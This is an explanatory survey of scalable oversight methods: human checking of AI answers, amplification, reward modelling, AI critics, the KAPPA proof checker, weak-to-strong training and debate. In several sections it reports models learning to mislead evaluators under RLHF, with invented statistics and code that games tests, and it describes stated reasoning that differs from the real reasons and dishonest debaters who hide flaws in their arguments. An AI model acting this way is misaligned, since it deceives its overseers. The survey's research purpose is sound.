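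It is reasonable to become slightly more confident after such a search. Suppose someone starts out 75 per cent sure that an answer is right, and a search turns up a contradiction for 20 per cent of wrong answers and 5 per cent of right ones. She should become 78 per cent sure if she finds nothing and drop to 43 per cent if she finds a contradiction. Her average confidence in wrong answers should therefore fall to about 71 per cent. The participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose instead, which suggests that they gave too much weight to finding nothing, or to finding support for some part of the answer. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they weren't wholly misled.

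GPT-4's research questions were not much help. Of the questions for the twelve problems it had answered wrongly, specialists judged only 39 per cent likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer. Recchia and colleagues stress that their results apply to simple methods and lay judges, and that stronger methods might do better.

What people read while checking an answer also affects how well they judge it. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants checked AI-generated answers against a document. Those who saw only the most relevant passages judged about as well as those who saw the whole document, and faster. Those who read an AI's explanation of whether the document supported the answer were also fast, but they trusted the explanation too much and made more mistakes. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) similarly found that an AI's verdicts and confidence scores led people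 checking individual facts to rely on it too heavily, while search results and pieces of evidence did not.

Help that makes people as accurate as the system may not make them better at catching its errors. Xu and colleagues took the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, with an explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, just above the model's own 37.7, but mostly because they agreed with the model more often when it was right. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on the questions the model got right and by only 5.3 on those it got wrong, and the smaller rise could have been due to chance.

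### Answers trained to win approval

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training then makes highly rated kinds of answers more common. If the raters approve answers that only look right, the language model could learn to produce those instead of correct ones.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with small models. One model answered questions about long stories, choosing between two possible answers and arguing for its choice. The researchers trained one version of it using ratings of arguments about such stories and another using general ratings of chatbot answers. A second model wrote programs, and its training rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, as a stand-in for a hurried human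 check. Then 35 readers had three minutes to judge each story answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run.

| Task | Wrong answers accepted, before → after training | All judgements that were mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific ratings | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Stories, general ratings | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
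| Programs | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models' real accuracy hardly changed. The story model became better at defending wrong choices, sometimes with invented statistics. Before training, a wrong program usually failed the first test a student wrote. Afterwards, some wrong programs passed all of the student's three to five tests, and the code was harder to read.

The evaluators did only a little better than the baseline to begin with. With general ratings, the story model was right about 52 per cent of the time before training and 50 per cent after. Accepting every answer would have been wrong about 48 per cent of the time before training and 50 per cent after, so training cut the readers' advantage from about seven points to two. With task-specific ratings, the readers did worse than a coin toss after training. The programming model was right only about 35 per cent of the time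 before training, so the baseline there is rejecting every answer. The students did slightly better than that at first and probably worse after training.

Later work has weakened the study's main conclusion. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the stories had been cut so short in training that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model that predicted ratings was not given the story at all. The story model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

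Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general ratings, using the full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. They did not rerun the other two versions or repeat the tests with human evaluators. Wen and colleagues defended the missing information as realistic, because human raters can't read everything either.

Given this critique, the study is poor evidence that ordinary training on approval makes models misleading, though the critics think the risk is plausible. Its measurements of the evaluators still show the narrower result that people accept more of a model's mistakes when the model cannot work out the right answer and its training rewards it for winning approval anyway. An operator could create the same conditions by training a system on questions that neither it nor its raters can answer.

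### The unit distance counterexample

Mathematicians had much better conditions for judging a result that OpenAI announced in May 2026. Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than n pairs. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any ε above zero, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. An internal OpenAI model found arrangements with more than n^(1+ε) pairs for some fixed ε above zero.

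Alon, Bloom and colleagues verified a short version of the proof and published it in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026). The proof takes points from a lattice, a regular grid, in a space of many dimensions and projects them onto the plane. Suppose U different steps along the lattice become steps of length one in the plane, and take the lattice points in a region of radius R. Any point in the smaller region of radius R − 1 stays inside the larger one after any of these steps. The number of unit-distance pairs is therefore at least U/2 times the number of points in the smaller region.

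The number of points and the number of pairs both grow exponentially with f, a number that measures the dimension. There are at most Aᶠ points, and twice the number of pairs is at least Bᶠ. If A and B stay fixed and B is larger than A, the number of pairs grows at least as fast as the number of points raised to the power log B / log A, which is above 1, and this contradicts the conjecture. The hard part is finding suitable lattices in ever more dimensions, which requires algebraic number theory.

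The nine mathematicians who rewrote the proof for readers put the new ideas into two lemmas and showed first how the theorem follows from them, so a reader knows from the start what each part is for. They also removed a delicate step in which the model's proof controlled many prime numbers at once and had to balance how many it used against the size of another quantity. Will Sawin, one of the nine, noticed after reading the proof that a single prime is enough.

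They also identified which steps were known theorems, so that readers wouldn't have to check those again, and worked through a numerical example. One of these theorems guarantees infinitely many lattices if a certain group has at most d²/4 relations, where d is the number of its generators. The example has five generators and at most six relations. Since 25/4 is 6.25, a reader can check the condition in her head.

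The example's exponent exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any excess refutes the conjecture. Senger (2026), in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*, reports that Sawin soon obtained an explicit exponent of 1.014114. Sawin probably could not have improved the argument so quickly without understanding it.

One of the nine, Victor Wang, writes that checking went relatively smoothly because the complete argument takes only a few pages. He thinks people might have been less willing to spend time on the details of a longer one. A reader also needs the right background. Timothy Gowers, another of the nine and a winner of the Fields Medal, says he doesn't know enough algebraic number theory to assess the proof in detail. OpenAI asked Daniel Litt to check the model's solution because he knows the relevant theory, and he soon convinced himself that it was correct.

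The first experts could therefore judge the model's proof without the rewriting. The proof was already valid, and people at OpenAI had used another AI tool to improve its presentation. The short version let many more mathematicians judge the argument and build on it.

Accepting the model's answer without checking would have given the right verdict here, but doing so every time would also have let through false claims of proof. Melanie Matchett Wood, also one of the nine, points out that a single success doesn't show how often AI systems have made such claims. She expects that it will often be easier for AI systems to convince people they have a proof than to produce a correct one.

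Wood also believes the same group could have found the counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent on the model's solution. Nobody had a reason to bring them together, because most experts believed the conjecture. If she is right, the case shows how well experts judge an answer they had not thought to look for, which is easier than judging one beyond their ability.

### Experts with time and tools

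Most participants in the experiments were laypeople with a few minutes for each answer. The experiments suggest that experts with more time would do better. Small groups of readers with no time limit produced the answer key for the story questions, and in the study with 48 questions, specialists verified the correct answers that the freelancers often missed.

Experts also find errors in long and difficult proofs. After Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, a reviewer found a serious flaw that took Wiles another year to repair, according to Live Science. Proof assistants and AI audits, like those of the *Annals* theorems, extend what experts can check.

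But expertise and time are not always enough to check a proof. According to The Indian Express, referees spent years on Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture and could not certify it as a whole, so Hales used a computer to check it. The *Annals* also published the seven theorems that were false as written.

The reply is convincing for an argument like the unit distance proof, which is short, fully written out and based on theorems that specialists know well. It is less convincing when an answer rests on something the experts don't know either. A materials scientist could check the chemistry in a new theory of how a composite bridge support ages, but not whether the theory leaves out a form of decay that nobody has observed.

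## Dividing the check and using AI systems to help

If a materials scientist can check only the chemistry in a theory of ageing, someone else may be able to check its statistics. Dividing a check this way takes three steps. Someone breaks the main question into smaller ones whose answers together settle it, people answer the smaller questions they are able to judge, and a rule combines their answers into a single verdict.

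For the composite bridge support, the small questions might be whether the new material is as strong as claimed, whether the stresses stay within that strength, whether the foundation goes deeper than scour can reach, and whether the ageing theory correctly predicts how older composites aged. The simplest rule is to accept the design only if every verdict is favourable.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) works through a larger example, choosing between two designs for a public transit system. It splits the choice into questions about usefulness, cost and risk, then splits those again. To estimate the construction cost, for instance, someone finds comparable projects, estimates what they cost and works out how this one differs. A person can do that without understanding the rest of the plan. But whoever combines the answers still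 has to decide how much money a shorter wait is worth, which none of the smaller questions covers.

### Two training procedures from 2018

A question of this size can have hundreds of parts, too many for people to answer. Two proposals from 2018 would train AI systems to answer most of them.

Christiano and colleagues call theirs iterated amplification. One round goes as follows:

1. A person receives a question and writes several smaller ones that would help to answer it.
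2. Copies of an AI model answer the smaller questions.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Training adjusts the model so that it gives this combined answer directly.

At first the model answers at random, so the person can answer only questions easy enough to do without its help. The model learns to copy those answers. Once it answers easy questions reliably, the person can use its answers to handle slightly harder ones, which the model learns next. To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, and it generates the training examples.

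The experiments used five kinds of puzzle, with a short program in place of the person. In one, the model is given a rule for shuffling 64 objects and must work out where an object ends up after several repetitions. A question about 20 repetitions splits into two questions about 10: where the object lands after the first 10, and where an object starting from there lands after 10 more. The model learned all five almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments give no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real questions.

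*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) makes the other proposal, recursive reward modelling, in which the person rates answers instead of composing them. She first trains helpers on narrow tasks that she can rate unaided, such as summarising a plot. The helpers then help her rate another system on a harder task, such as writing a novel. Reading every draft would take too long, so they summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Once trained, the novel-writing system can help her rate yet another system. The procedure relies on judging being easier than doing, which Leike and colleagues state as an assumption.

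They warn that the helpers must cover every aspect of the result, because training can push an unrated aspect in any direction. A specification that omits scour fails in the same way, except that training would search for designs that exploit the omission. They suggest having one system propose how to divide the rating and another look for what the division leaves out. They leave open whether a helper's mistakes cause larger mistakes in the system trained with its help.

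### How errors add up

Suppose a check has 100 steps and an evaluator judges each one correctly with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that she judges all 100 correctly is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Christiano and colleagues saw a mild form of this in their puzzles, where accuracy fell slightly with each extra level of splitting because each right answer depended on several from the level below.

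The harm from an evaluator's mistakes depends on whether she rejects sound steps or passes flawed ones. If she has an independent 1 per cent chance of misjudging each of 100 steps, and rejects the answer whenever one step fails, she will reject a completely sound answer 63 per cent of the time. But if one step is flawed, she has only a 1 per cent chance of passing that step. At this error rate, a long check mostly produces false rejections.

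False rejections take little work to correct. If a second person rechecks only the steps that the first one rejected, and a rejection counts only when both agree, a sound answer now gets through 99 per cent of the time, for about one extra verdict. But the chance of passing a flawed step rises from 1 to 2 per cent, because either person can miss the flaw.

Having three people check every step and taking the majority verdict reduces both kinds of error. The majority is wrong only if at least two of the three are, which happens on about 3 steps in 10,000, so the chance that all 100 majority verdicts are right is 97 per cent. This takes 300 verdicts, but the operator can get the same result with about 202 by having two people check every step and calling in the third only when they disagree.

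All of this assumes that people err independently, and they often don't. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, researchers at Google DeepMind asked people whether sentences written by an AI model were accurate. Individuals were right 75.1 per cent of the time, and a majority vote among the people who rated each sentence, between five and six on average, was right 80.6 per cent of the time. If five people with the same individual accuracy had erred independently, their majority vote would have been right about 90 per cent of the time. The actual vote probably fell short because some sentences misled most of the people who read them.

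### Quality that lies in no single part

Every part of an answer can pass its check while the whole fails. One engineer may approve a bridge support assuming the deck holds it steady against the current, while another approves the deck assuming the support stays steady on its own. Questions about how the parts fit together can catch this, but whoever divides the check has to think of them. Such questions help less with a novel, which can have a clear plot, consistent characters and correct grammar and still be dull.

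Deception may be another such case. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini split questions into subtasks, answer each one and give its confidence. People answered the subtasks where its confidence was below 0.8, and the model combined all the answers. This raised people's accuracy on the questions where the model had been least sure, by 25 percentage points for questions about long stories, 18 for hard academic questions and 10 for factual questions that needed a web search. It did not improve their accuracy on three sets of questions about whether someone was being deceptive.

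They attribute this to the model dividing up what a conversation was about, when the question was whether a speaker was acting deceptively. A better division might have worked better. The tests were also small, with only about ten questions from each deception set and thirty or fewer from each of the three others. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a method that works for finding facts will also work for detecting lies.

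### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Sometimes a question can't be split into parts, but the expertise needed to answer it is split among specialists. A heart specialist may be sure that a patient doesn't have heart disease without knowing what the patient does have. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025), a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, shows how to measure an AI system's accuracy from such judgements, even if nobody can supply the right answers.

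Suppose each question has K possible answers, each belonging to a different specialty. For each question the operator picks a specialty at random and asks its expert whether the answer lies there. Usually the expert says no, which rules out one option. If the system's own answer is right, it can't be the option that the expert ruled out. If it is wrong, it is one of K − 1 wrong options, each equally likely to be the one ruled out. Let q be the share of these questions on which the system's answer differs from the ruled-out option. The system's accuracy A is then

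A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

With four options and q at 90 per cent, A is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70 per cent.

A ruled-out option carries less information than a right answer, so the operator needs more of them for the same precision. Matching n right answers takes (1 + (K − 2)/A) × n ruled-out options, where K is the number of options per question and A is the share of questions the system gets right. That is nearly four times as many with four options and a system that is right 70 per cent of the time, and 71 times as many with sixteen options and a system that is right 20 per cent of the time.

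On summaries of medical papers, the method estimated a model's accuracy at 68.8 per cent, compared with 70.4 per cent when measured with correct labels. It did badly on a small set of company reports from sixteen industries, where it estimated 10.8 per cent compared with 19.4, with a standard deviation of about 16 points. In both tests, Yin and colleagues generated the experts' judgements from the answer keys without using specialists, so the results confirm the arithmetic but don't show how often real experts would rule out the right answer.

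The formula gives an average over many questions, so an evaluator can't use it to determine whether a particular answer is right. A specialist can refute that answer only if it falls in their field. The method also needs a fixed list of options. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open questions can be put in this form, such as which component of a large program contains a fault. The engineers responsible for each component can say whether the fault is in theirs.

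### Grading reasoning step by step

Language models often write out their reasoning in steps before they answer, so an evaluator can grade each step instead of only the result. Suppose a pupil simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes. The answer is right, so someone who grades only results will approve it, and the pupil will go on to incorrectly simplify 26/63 to 2/3. Someone who grades the steps will object to the crossing out. In training, the model can also learn from step grades where it went wrong, which it can't learn from a single grade for the answer.

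The evaluator still has to understand each step, and a short step can be as hard for her to understand as the whole argument. She can also approve every step without noticing that one is missing. For instance, a proof that divides by a number s doesn't cover the case where s is zero.

Another limit is that the written steps may not match how the system reached its answer. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) includes this mismatch in its list of failures, though it counts this kind of supervision among the main ways to make AI systems more trustworthy. The mismatch doesn't matter for a proof, because a valid written argument establishes the theorem however the system found it, but it does matter when a system recommends a supplier for reasons other than the ones it gives.

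### Critics that point to flaws

An AI critic is a model that points out possible flaws in an answer for a person to check. Confirming a flaw is usually much easier than finding it, so a good criticism gives the person an easily checked proof that the answer is wrong.

In OpenAI's *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), people who saw a model's criticisms of answers found more flaws than people working alone, in about the same time. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but some were serious. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained critic models for computer code. On code with naturally occurring mistakes, people preferred the models' criticisms to human ones in 63 per cent of cases, and the models caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but they also reported bugs that did not exist. Reviewers working with a model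 caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones.

The Google DeepMind study of sentences narrowed people's job to the sentences its AI fact-checker was least confident about. The fact-checker was right on 87.7 per cent of all 1,918 sentences, much more often than the human majority. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, people were right 71.3 per cent of the time and the fact-checker only 60.5 per cent. Leaving just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent, and showing people the evidence the fact-checker had found raised it to 91.3 per cent. As people became more practised, the evidence stopped helping them, and the fact-checker's more explicit forms of advice began to make their judgements worse.

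### Checking statistics papers with KAPPA

*KAPPA* (She and Wang, October 2026) describes a tool of the same name that combines step-by-step grading, AI critics and the proof assistant Lean. For each theorem or lemma in a statistics paper, one AI agent writes the statement in Lean, with a small separate claim for each step of the printed proof. Another agent compares this translation with the paper. A prover then tries to prove each claim, following the paper's own argument. If a step fails, a further agent looks for a counterexample, and the tool reports a flaw only after yet another agent has confirmed it.

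Unlike the system that wrote OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in Lean, the prover has to follow the printed argument, because the aim is to check the paper. KAPPA therefore reports a step it can't justify, even when the theorem is true.

She and Wang wrote four short test papers with deliberate errors and recorded the correct verdicts in advance. One paper claims that the sample variance of a set of observations is never larger than the average of their squares. KAPPA refuted this with the observations 1 and −1. Their squares average 1, but their sample variance is 2, because the formula divides by one less than the number of observations. A statistician can confirm the criticism in a few seconds without trusting the tool.

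Of KAPPA's 19 verdicts on these papers, 17 matched the answer key or an outcome it allowed. She and Wang later decided that one of the other two was better than their own verdict. The other arose from a gap in their rules about facts that a paper calls "well known". They had written the papers to exercise the tool's features, so the score is a poor guide to how it would do on real papers.

A stronger test used three published papers that their authors had later corrected. KAPPA received the uncorrected versions and found each corrected error at the step identified in the correction. It also reported nine problems that weren't in the corrections, and She and Wang confirmed all nine by hand. Most were missing conditions for extreme cases, but two were theorems that are false as stated.

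The same language model also found all three published errors when it worked with Lean but without KAPPA's procedure. The procedure mainly made the verdicts easier to trust. Without it, six of the model's 23 verdicts on these papers relied on an unstated assumption, proved less than the paper claims or lacked Lean evidence, while none of KAPPA's verdicts had these problems. A first check with KAPPA took one to three hours and cost between $10 and $65.

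She and Wang chose the three papers knowing what was wrong with them, and the models may have seen two of the corrections in training. The third correction appeared after the models' training data ended, which makes that success more convincing. The case studies cover a total of 42 results, each checked once, which She and Wang consider too few to estimate error rates. They used Anthropic's Claude models for writing and reviewing, and Anthropic partly funded the work.

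### Mistakes that a critic shares

A critic may approve a wrong answer because it makes the same mistake as the system that produced it.

Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and a critic catches 80 per cent of the wrong answers without ever objecting to a right one. If the critic's misses are unrelated to the causes of the system's errors, 20 wrong answers remain. A second, equally accurate critic whose misses are independent of both reduces that to 4. Now suppose that 60 of the 100 errors come from a misunderstanding that the system and both critics share, so neither critic can catch them. Each critic still catches 80 per cent of the other 40.

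| Wrong answers remaining | No critic | One critic | Two critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 100 | 20 | 4 |
| 60 shared mistakes | 100 | 68 | about 62 |

When the critics share mistakes, the second critic adds almost nothing, and no number of similar critics would bring the total below 60. The operator may not notice, because the critics still catch 80 per cent of ordinary slips in a test.

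*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) tried out a form of peer review shared between people and an AI system, and it includes a small example of a model judging its own work. The system wrote a critique of a research paper. When it later examined that critique, it found no faults and inferred a score of 8 for the paper. Four people who read the same critique gave the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The system did find faults in human reviewers' critiques, calling some superficial or inaccurate. One critique can't show a general pattern, and the people may have been wrong rather than the system.

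Using critics from different developers should remove some shared mistakes, but not those that the models all learned from the same texts. KAPPA uses a stronger Claude model for reviewing than for writing, which helps catch slips but may not help with a misunderstanding common to all Claude models. Its best protection is the Lean kernel, which doesn't work like a language model and can't make the same mistakes through misunderstanding. But KAPPA still relies on Claude to compare the Lean statement with the paper.

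Asking for criticisms that people can confirm, like the observations 1 and −1, protects the evaluator from false alarms. It does nothing about the 60 shared mistakes, because on those the critic is silent, and silence gives her nothing to confirm. (Some researchers would instead reward a second system for arguing against the answer.)

People are the critics most different from the AI, so the operator can have them check a random sample of the answers that the AI critic approved. In the example with 68 wrong answers left among 968, a sample of 50 has a 97 per cent chance of including at least one. The evaluator still has to recognise it, and the evidence on that is discouraging. Across the eight harder question sets used by Xu and colleagues, the model was wrong and people were right on only 8.9 per cent of questions. The model's confidence didn't indicate which questions these were, so having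 people answer the questions it was least confident about raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. This is consistent with a meta-analysis of 106 studies, cited in *READY or Not* (2026), in which people and AI systems together did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

Specialists would probably catch more errors, but the Google DeepMind study shows that even ordinary raters can help if the operator knows where the AI system is weak. In that study, the fact-checker's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy, and people did better than the fact-checker where its confidence was low. An operator should test whether both conditions hold before relying on human spot checks to catch errors that a critic misses.

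### Training a stronger model on weaker labels

The methods above try to improve the evaluator's judgement. In weak-to-strong training, a stronger model instead learns from a weaker evaluator's labels, including her mistakes. The method relies on the model becoming more accurate than the evaluator, and researchers measure whether it does. Yin and colleagues mention that this could happen if the labels draw out knowledge the model already has.

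Whether a model trained on the bridge engineer's labels can become more accurate than she is depends on the kind of mistakes she makes. Suppose she labels 1,000 designs as safe or unsafe and gets 900 right. If her 100 mistakes are scattered slips, no simple rule predicts them. A model that already has a good idea of what makes a structure safe will fit her labels best by using that idea, and may be right more than 90 per cent of the time. But if all 100 mistakes came from rejecting sound branching supports because they looked odd, the simple rule "safe by ordinary standards, and not branching" fits every label. A model that learns well from her labels will then learn to reject branching supports too.

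Combining several weak evaluators can help. *EnsemW2S* (2024) trains a group of weaker models only on human-level data, then merges their output to teach a stronger model. It reports significant gains, including on data unlike the training set. As with critics, merging removes mistakes the weaker models make separately but keeps those they share.

Even with better labels, researchers need questions whose answers they already know to measure whether a stronger model has surpassed its teacher. An operator who uses this method because nobody can judge the answers has no such questions. If the trained model disagrees with her about a branching support, she can't tell from the disagreement alone which of them is right.

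## Debate between two systems before a weaker judge

When an engineer and an AI system disagree about a branching support, she could ask a second system to argue against the first. In a debate, two AI systems argue before a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, who knows less than either of them. Training rewards each system only for winning, so one of them has a reason to find the flaw in an answer and show it to the judge, who doesn't have to find it alone.

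### The game proposed in 2018

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the game in five steps:

1. Both systems see the question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which system wins, for example by asking which one said the most useful true thing.
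5. One system's gain is the other's loss, so each tries to make its own win as likely as possible.

In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. One system answers Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate goes on until one system has nothing to add that would change the judge's mind. A system that switches to Hawaii halfway through loses, because it has given up on its own answer.

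The debate covers only one of the many lines of argument that bear on the question. The judge can rely on that line if each system chose its best reply at every turn, since the replies it left out would have done no better. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where a novice who can't judge a strong program's move can still watch two strong programs play on from it and count the score at the end.

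Debate is mainly a way to train systems. After training, the operator can take the answer and skip the argument. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting.

Their first experiment used handwritten digits, and the judge was an image classifier that was given only a few pixels of each digit. When two competing systems chose the pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent with six pixels and from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent with four. The systems could choose misleading pixels, but they couldn't lie about what a pixel showed.

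### One wrong invoice among 1,024

A short debate can settle a long calculation. Suppose a county has 1,024 invoices. One system, the proposer, says they add up to £5,000,000, and the other, the critic, says this is wrong. The judge has time to look up only one invoice.

The proposer must give separate totals for the first 512 invoices and the last 512, and the judge checks that the two add up to £5,000,000. If the overall total is wrong, at least one of these totals must be wrong, and the critic identifies a wrong one. The proposer then splits that half into two groups of 256, and so on. Ten rounds reduce 1,024 invoices to one, which the judge looks up.

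Suppose invoice 700 is for £100 but the proposer counted it as £1,000. The critic picks invoices 513 to 1,024, then 513 to 768, then 641 to 768, and after seven more rounds only invoice 700 is left. The proposer has committed to £1,000 but the invoice is for £100, so the critic wins. A proposer with the right total can't lose this way, because all its subtotals are also right.

The judge has done ten additions and looked up one number. A million invoices would take her only twenty rounds. Irving and colleagues use the same halving to count the prime numbers below a very large limit, and the judge finishes by testing whether a single number is prime.

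But debate saves only the judge's work, because the critic must have added up the invoices itself to know which half is wrong. If it guessed, it would have one chance in two of choosing the half with the error in each round, and one in 1,024 of reaching invoice 700. The judge would do as well by looking up an invoice at random.

### Interactive proofs and the PSPACE result

Computer scientists have studied exchanges like this, called interactive proofs, since the 1980s. A powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier of a claim, and the verifier chooses her questions as she goes.

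For instance, an evaluator who can't tell red from green has two balls that look identical to her, and a system with a camera claims that they differ in colour. She hides them, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the balls are the same colour, the system can only guess, and its chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is less than one in a million. If it is right all twenty times, she has good reason to believe that the colours differ.

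Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) give the two requirements of such a proof in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of a correct claim, and a cheating prover must have only a small chance of convincing her of a false one.

A debate has two provers on opposite sides. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a fast computer program to find out how much the second prover adds. This program can settle the questions in P on its own, and those in NP when one prover supplies answers and certificates.

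Adding a second system that can challenge the first lets a judge check more answers. The water company's evaluator couldn't confirm that a network of pipes was the shortest, because she would have had to rule out every shorter one. In a debate, the critic wins by producing a shorter network. If the critic can find one whenever one exists, the judge only has to compare two lengths.

Each extra turn allows harder questions. The theorem is that if the number of turns can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, then for every problem in PSPACE there is a quick judge before whom optimal debaters produce the right answer. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. It includes everything in NP and questions such as which player can force a win in Go when the number of turns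 is limited.

Optimal play requires each system to find a winning move whenever there is one, which for the hardest of these problems could take more time than any real computer has. Each system must also care only about winning, so that the two never cooperate to fool the judge, and the judge must never make a mistake. Guan and colleagues describe the assumption of optimal play as a guarantee that one of the two systems argues for the truth. Irving and colleagues call their result an analogy and don't expect trained systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

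A single prover can also convince a quick verifier of any claim in PSPACE, by a 1992 theorem. Researchers still turned to debate because that theorem's proof depends on the internal details of every step of the calculation, which nobody can examine for a step such as "ask a person whether this clause is fair". The debate result holds even when the calculation includes such steps.

### Flaws that neither side can find

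In 2020 Barnes pointed out that a dishonest system can break a false claim into many plausible parts, so neither system can tell which part is wrong. Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) illustrates it with the question of whether a number is prime.

Suppose the proposer claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is in fact the product of two 300-digit primes. The proposer divides the possible divisors up to the number's square root into 1,000 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no divisor. Only one of these claims is false. A fast test shows the critic that the number isn't prime, but to say which range contains the divisor, the critic would have to start factoring the number, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. If the critic guesses, it will almost certainly pick a true claim and lose.

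The critic could honestly say that one of the 1,000 claims is false but it doesn't know which. The judge can't accept this as an objection, because a dishonest critic could say the same about a sound argument. In this example she could run the fast test herself, but most questions don't have one. Because the proposer doesn't need to know where the flaw is either, it can easily make a dishonest argument here that is very hard to refute.

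### Three protocols and their assumptions

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, deal with the problem by making the proposer write out its whole calculation. The critic can stop it at any step, and the judge then checks only that step. The version for tasks that include human judgement has to allow for people disagreeing. If 70 per cent of reviewers would call a clause fair, the right result for that step is a 70 per cent chance of "yes". Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, set out the rules:

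1. The proposer states the probability that the next step comes out as "yes".
2. Each system supplies a random number, and the two together decide the outcome, so neither system can choose it.
3. The critic lets the debate continue or stops it, claiming that the stated probability is wrong.
4. If the critic stops it, the judge samples the disputed step many times and compares the result with the stated probability.
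5. If the critic never stops it, the outcome of the last step is the answer.

The number of samples depends on K, a measure of how far small errors in single steps can shift the final answer, and doesn't grow with the length of the calculation. The formula is 192 × (150K)² × log 100, which comes to about 20 million human judgements even when K is 1. These constants make the proof work, and nobody has tuned them for practical use.

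The protocol is "doubly efficient" because the honest system, like the judge, has to do only a manageable amount of work, even when its opponent has far more computing power. It adds the assumption that someone can write out a complete argument of manageable length, whereas debate was supposed to handle arguments too long for anyone to write out in full.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, by the same three researchers, the critic estimates how likely each part is to be true instead of having to find the false part. The proposer then has to show that one of the estimates is wrong. In the prime example, the critic could give each of the 1,000 claims a 99.9 per cent chance of being true. The proposer can't show that any of these estimates is far off, because it can't tell the false claim from the others. Yet if the claims are independent, the chance that all 1,000 are true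 is only 37 per cent, so the argument no longer supports its conclusion.

An honest proposer with 1,000 true claims would have the same difficulty, because it would have to prove that 99.9 should have been 100. The protocol therefore assumes that true answers have stable arguments, meaning arguments that still hold when the estimates for their parts are slightly wrong. Its guarantee also covers only the average over many questions, and the critic's winning strategy may depend on what the proposer does.

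*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol that removes those last two weaknesses. The critic either picks one part of the argument to dispute or shows that the argument is too sensitive to errors in its parts, in which case the proposer loses. The paper's example is a claim that counts as true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it.

If the proposer says 66 papers support the claim when at most 49 do, it is wrong about at least 17 of them. A critic that checks one of the 66 at random has about a one-in-four chance of finding an error. But if the proposer says only 50 papers support the claim, a single error overturns the majority, and the critic might have to check all 50. Under the new rules, the proposer can't use an argument that depends so heavily on every paper.

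The disputed statement can also be complicated, so the proposer may have to split it again. If there are three levels of splitting, each into 99 parts, and the critic has a one-in-four chance of picking a false part at each level, it reaches a false statement at the bottom in one debate out of 64. About 290 repetitions give it a 99 per cent chance of reaching at least one, while the full tree has 970,299 statements at the bottom. Honesty is each system's best strategy on every question, whatever the other one does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a box that takes questions and returns answers.

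They assume the same kind of stability as the 2025 protocol. This excludes many important arguments, because a mathematical proof fails if one step is wrong and a bridge fails if one foundation is bad. The theory also assumes that the human verdicts are correct. If a person judged the end of all 290 debates and wrongly rejected 1 per cent of true statements, she would reject at least one statement from a fully honest proposer about 95 per cent of the time.

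### Trials up to 2024

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer and the judge can question it. A fair trial should also include a judge who gets no help, since debate might do better than consultancy only because a persuasive adviser can mislead the judge.

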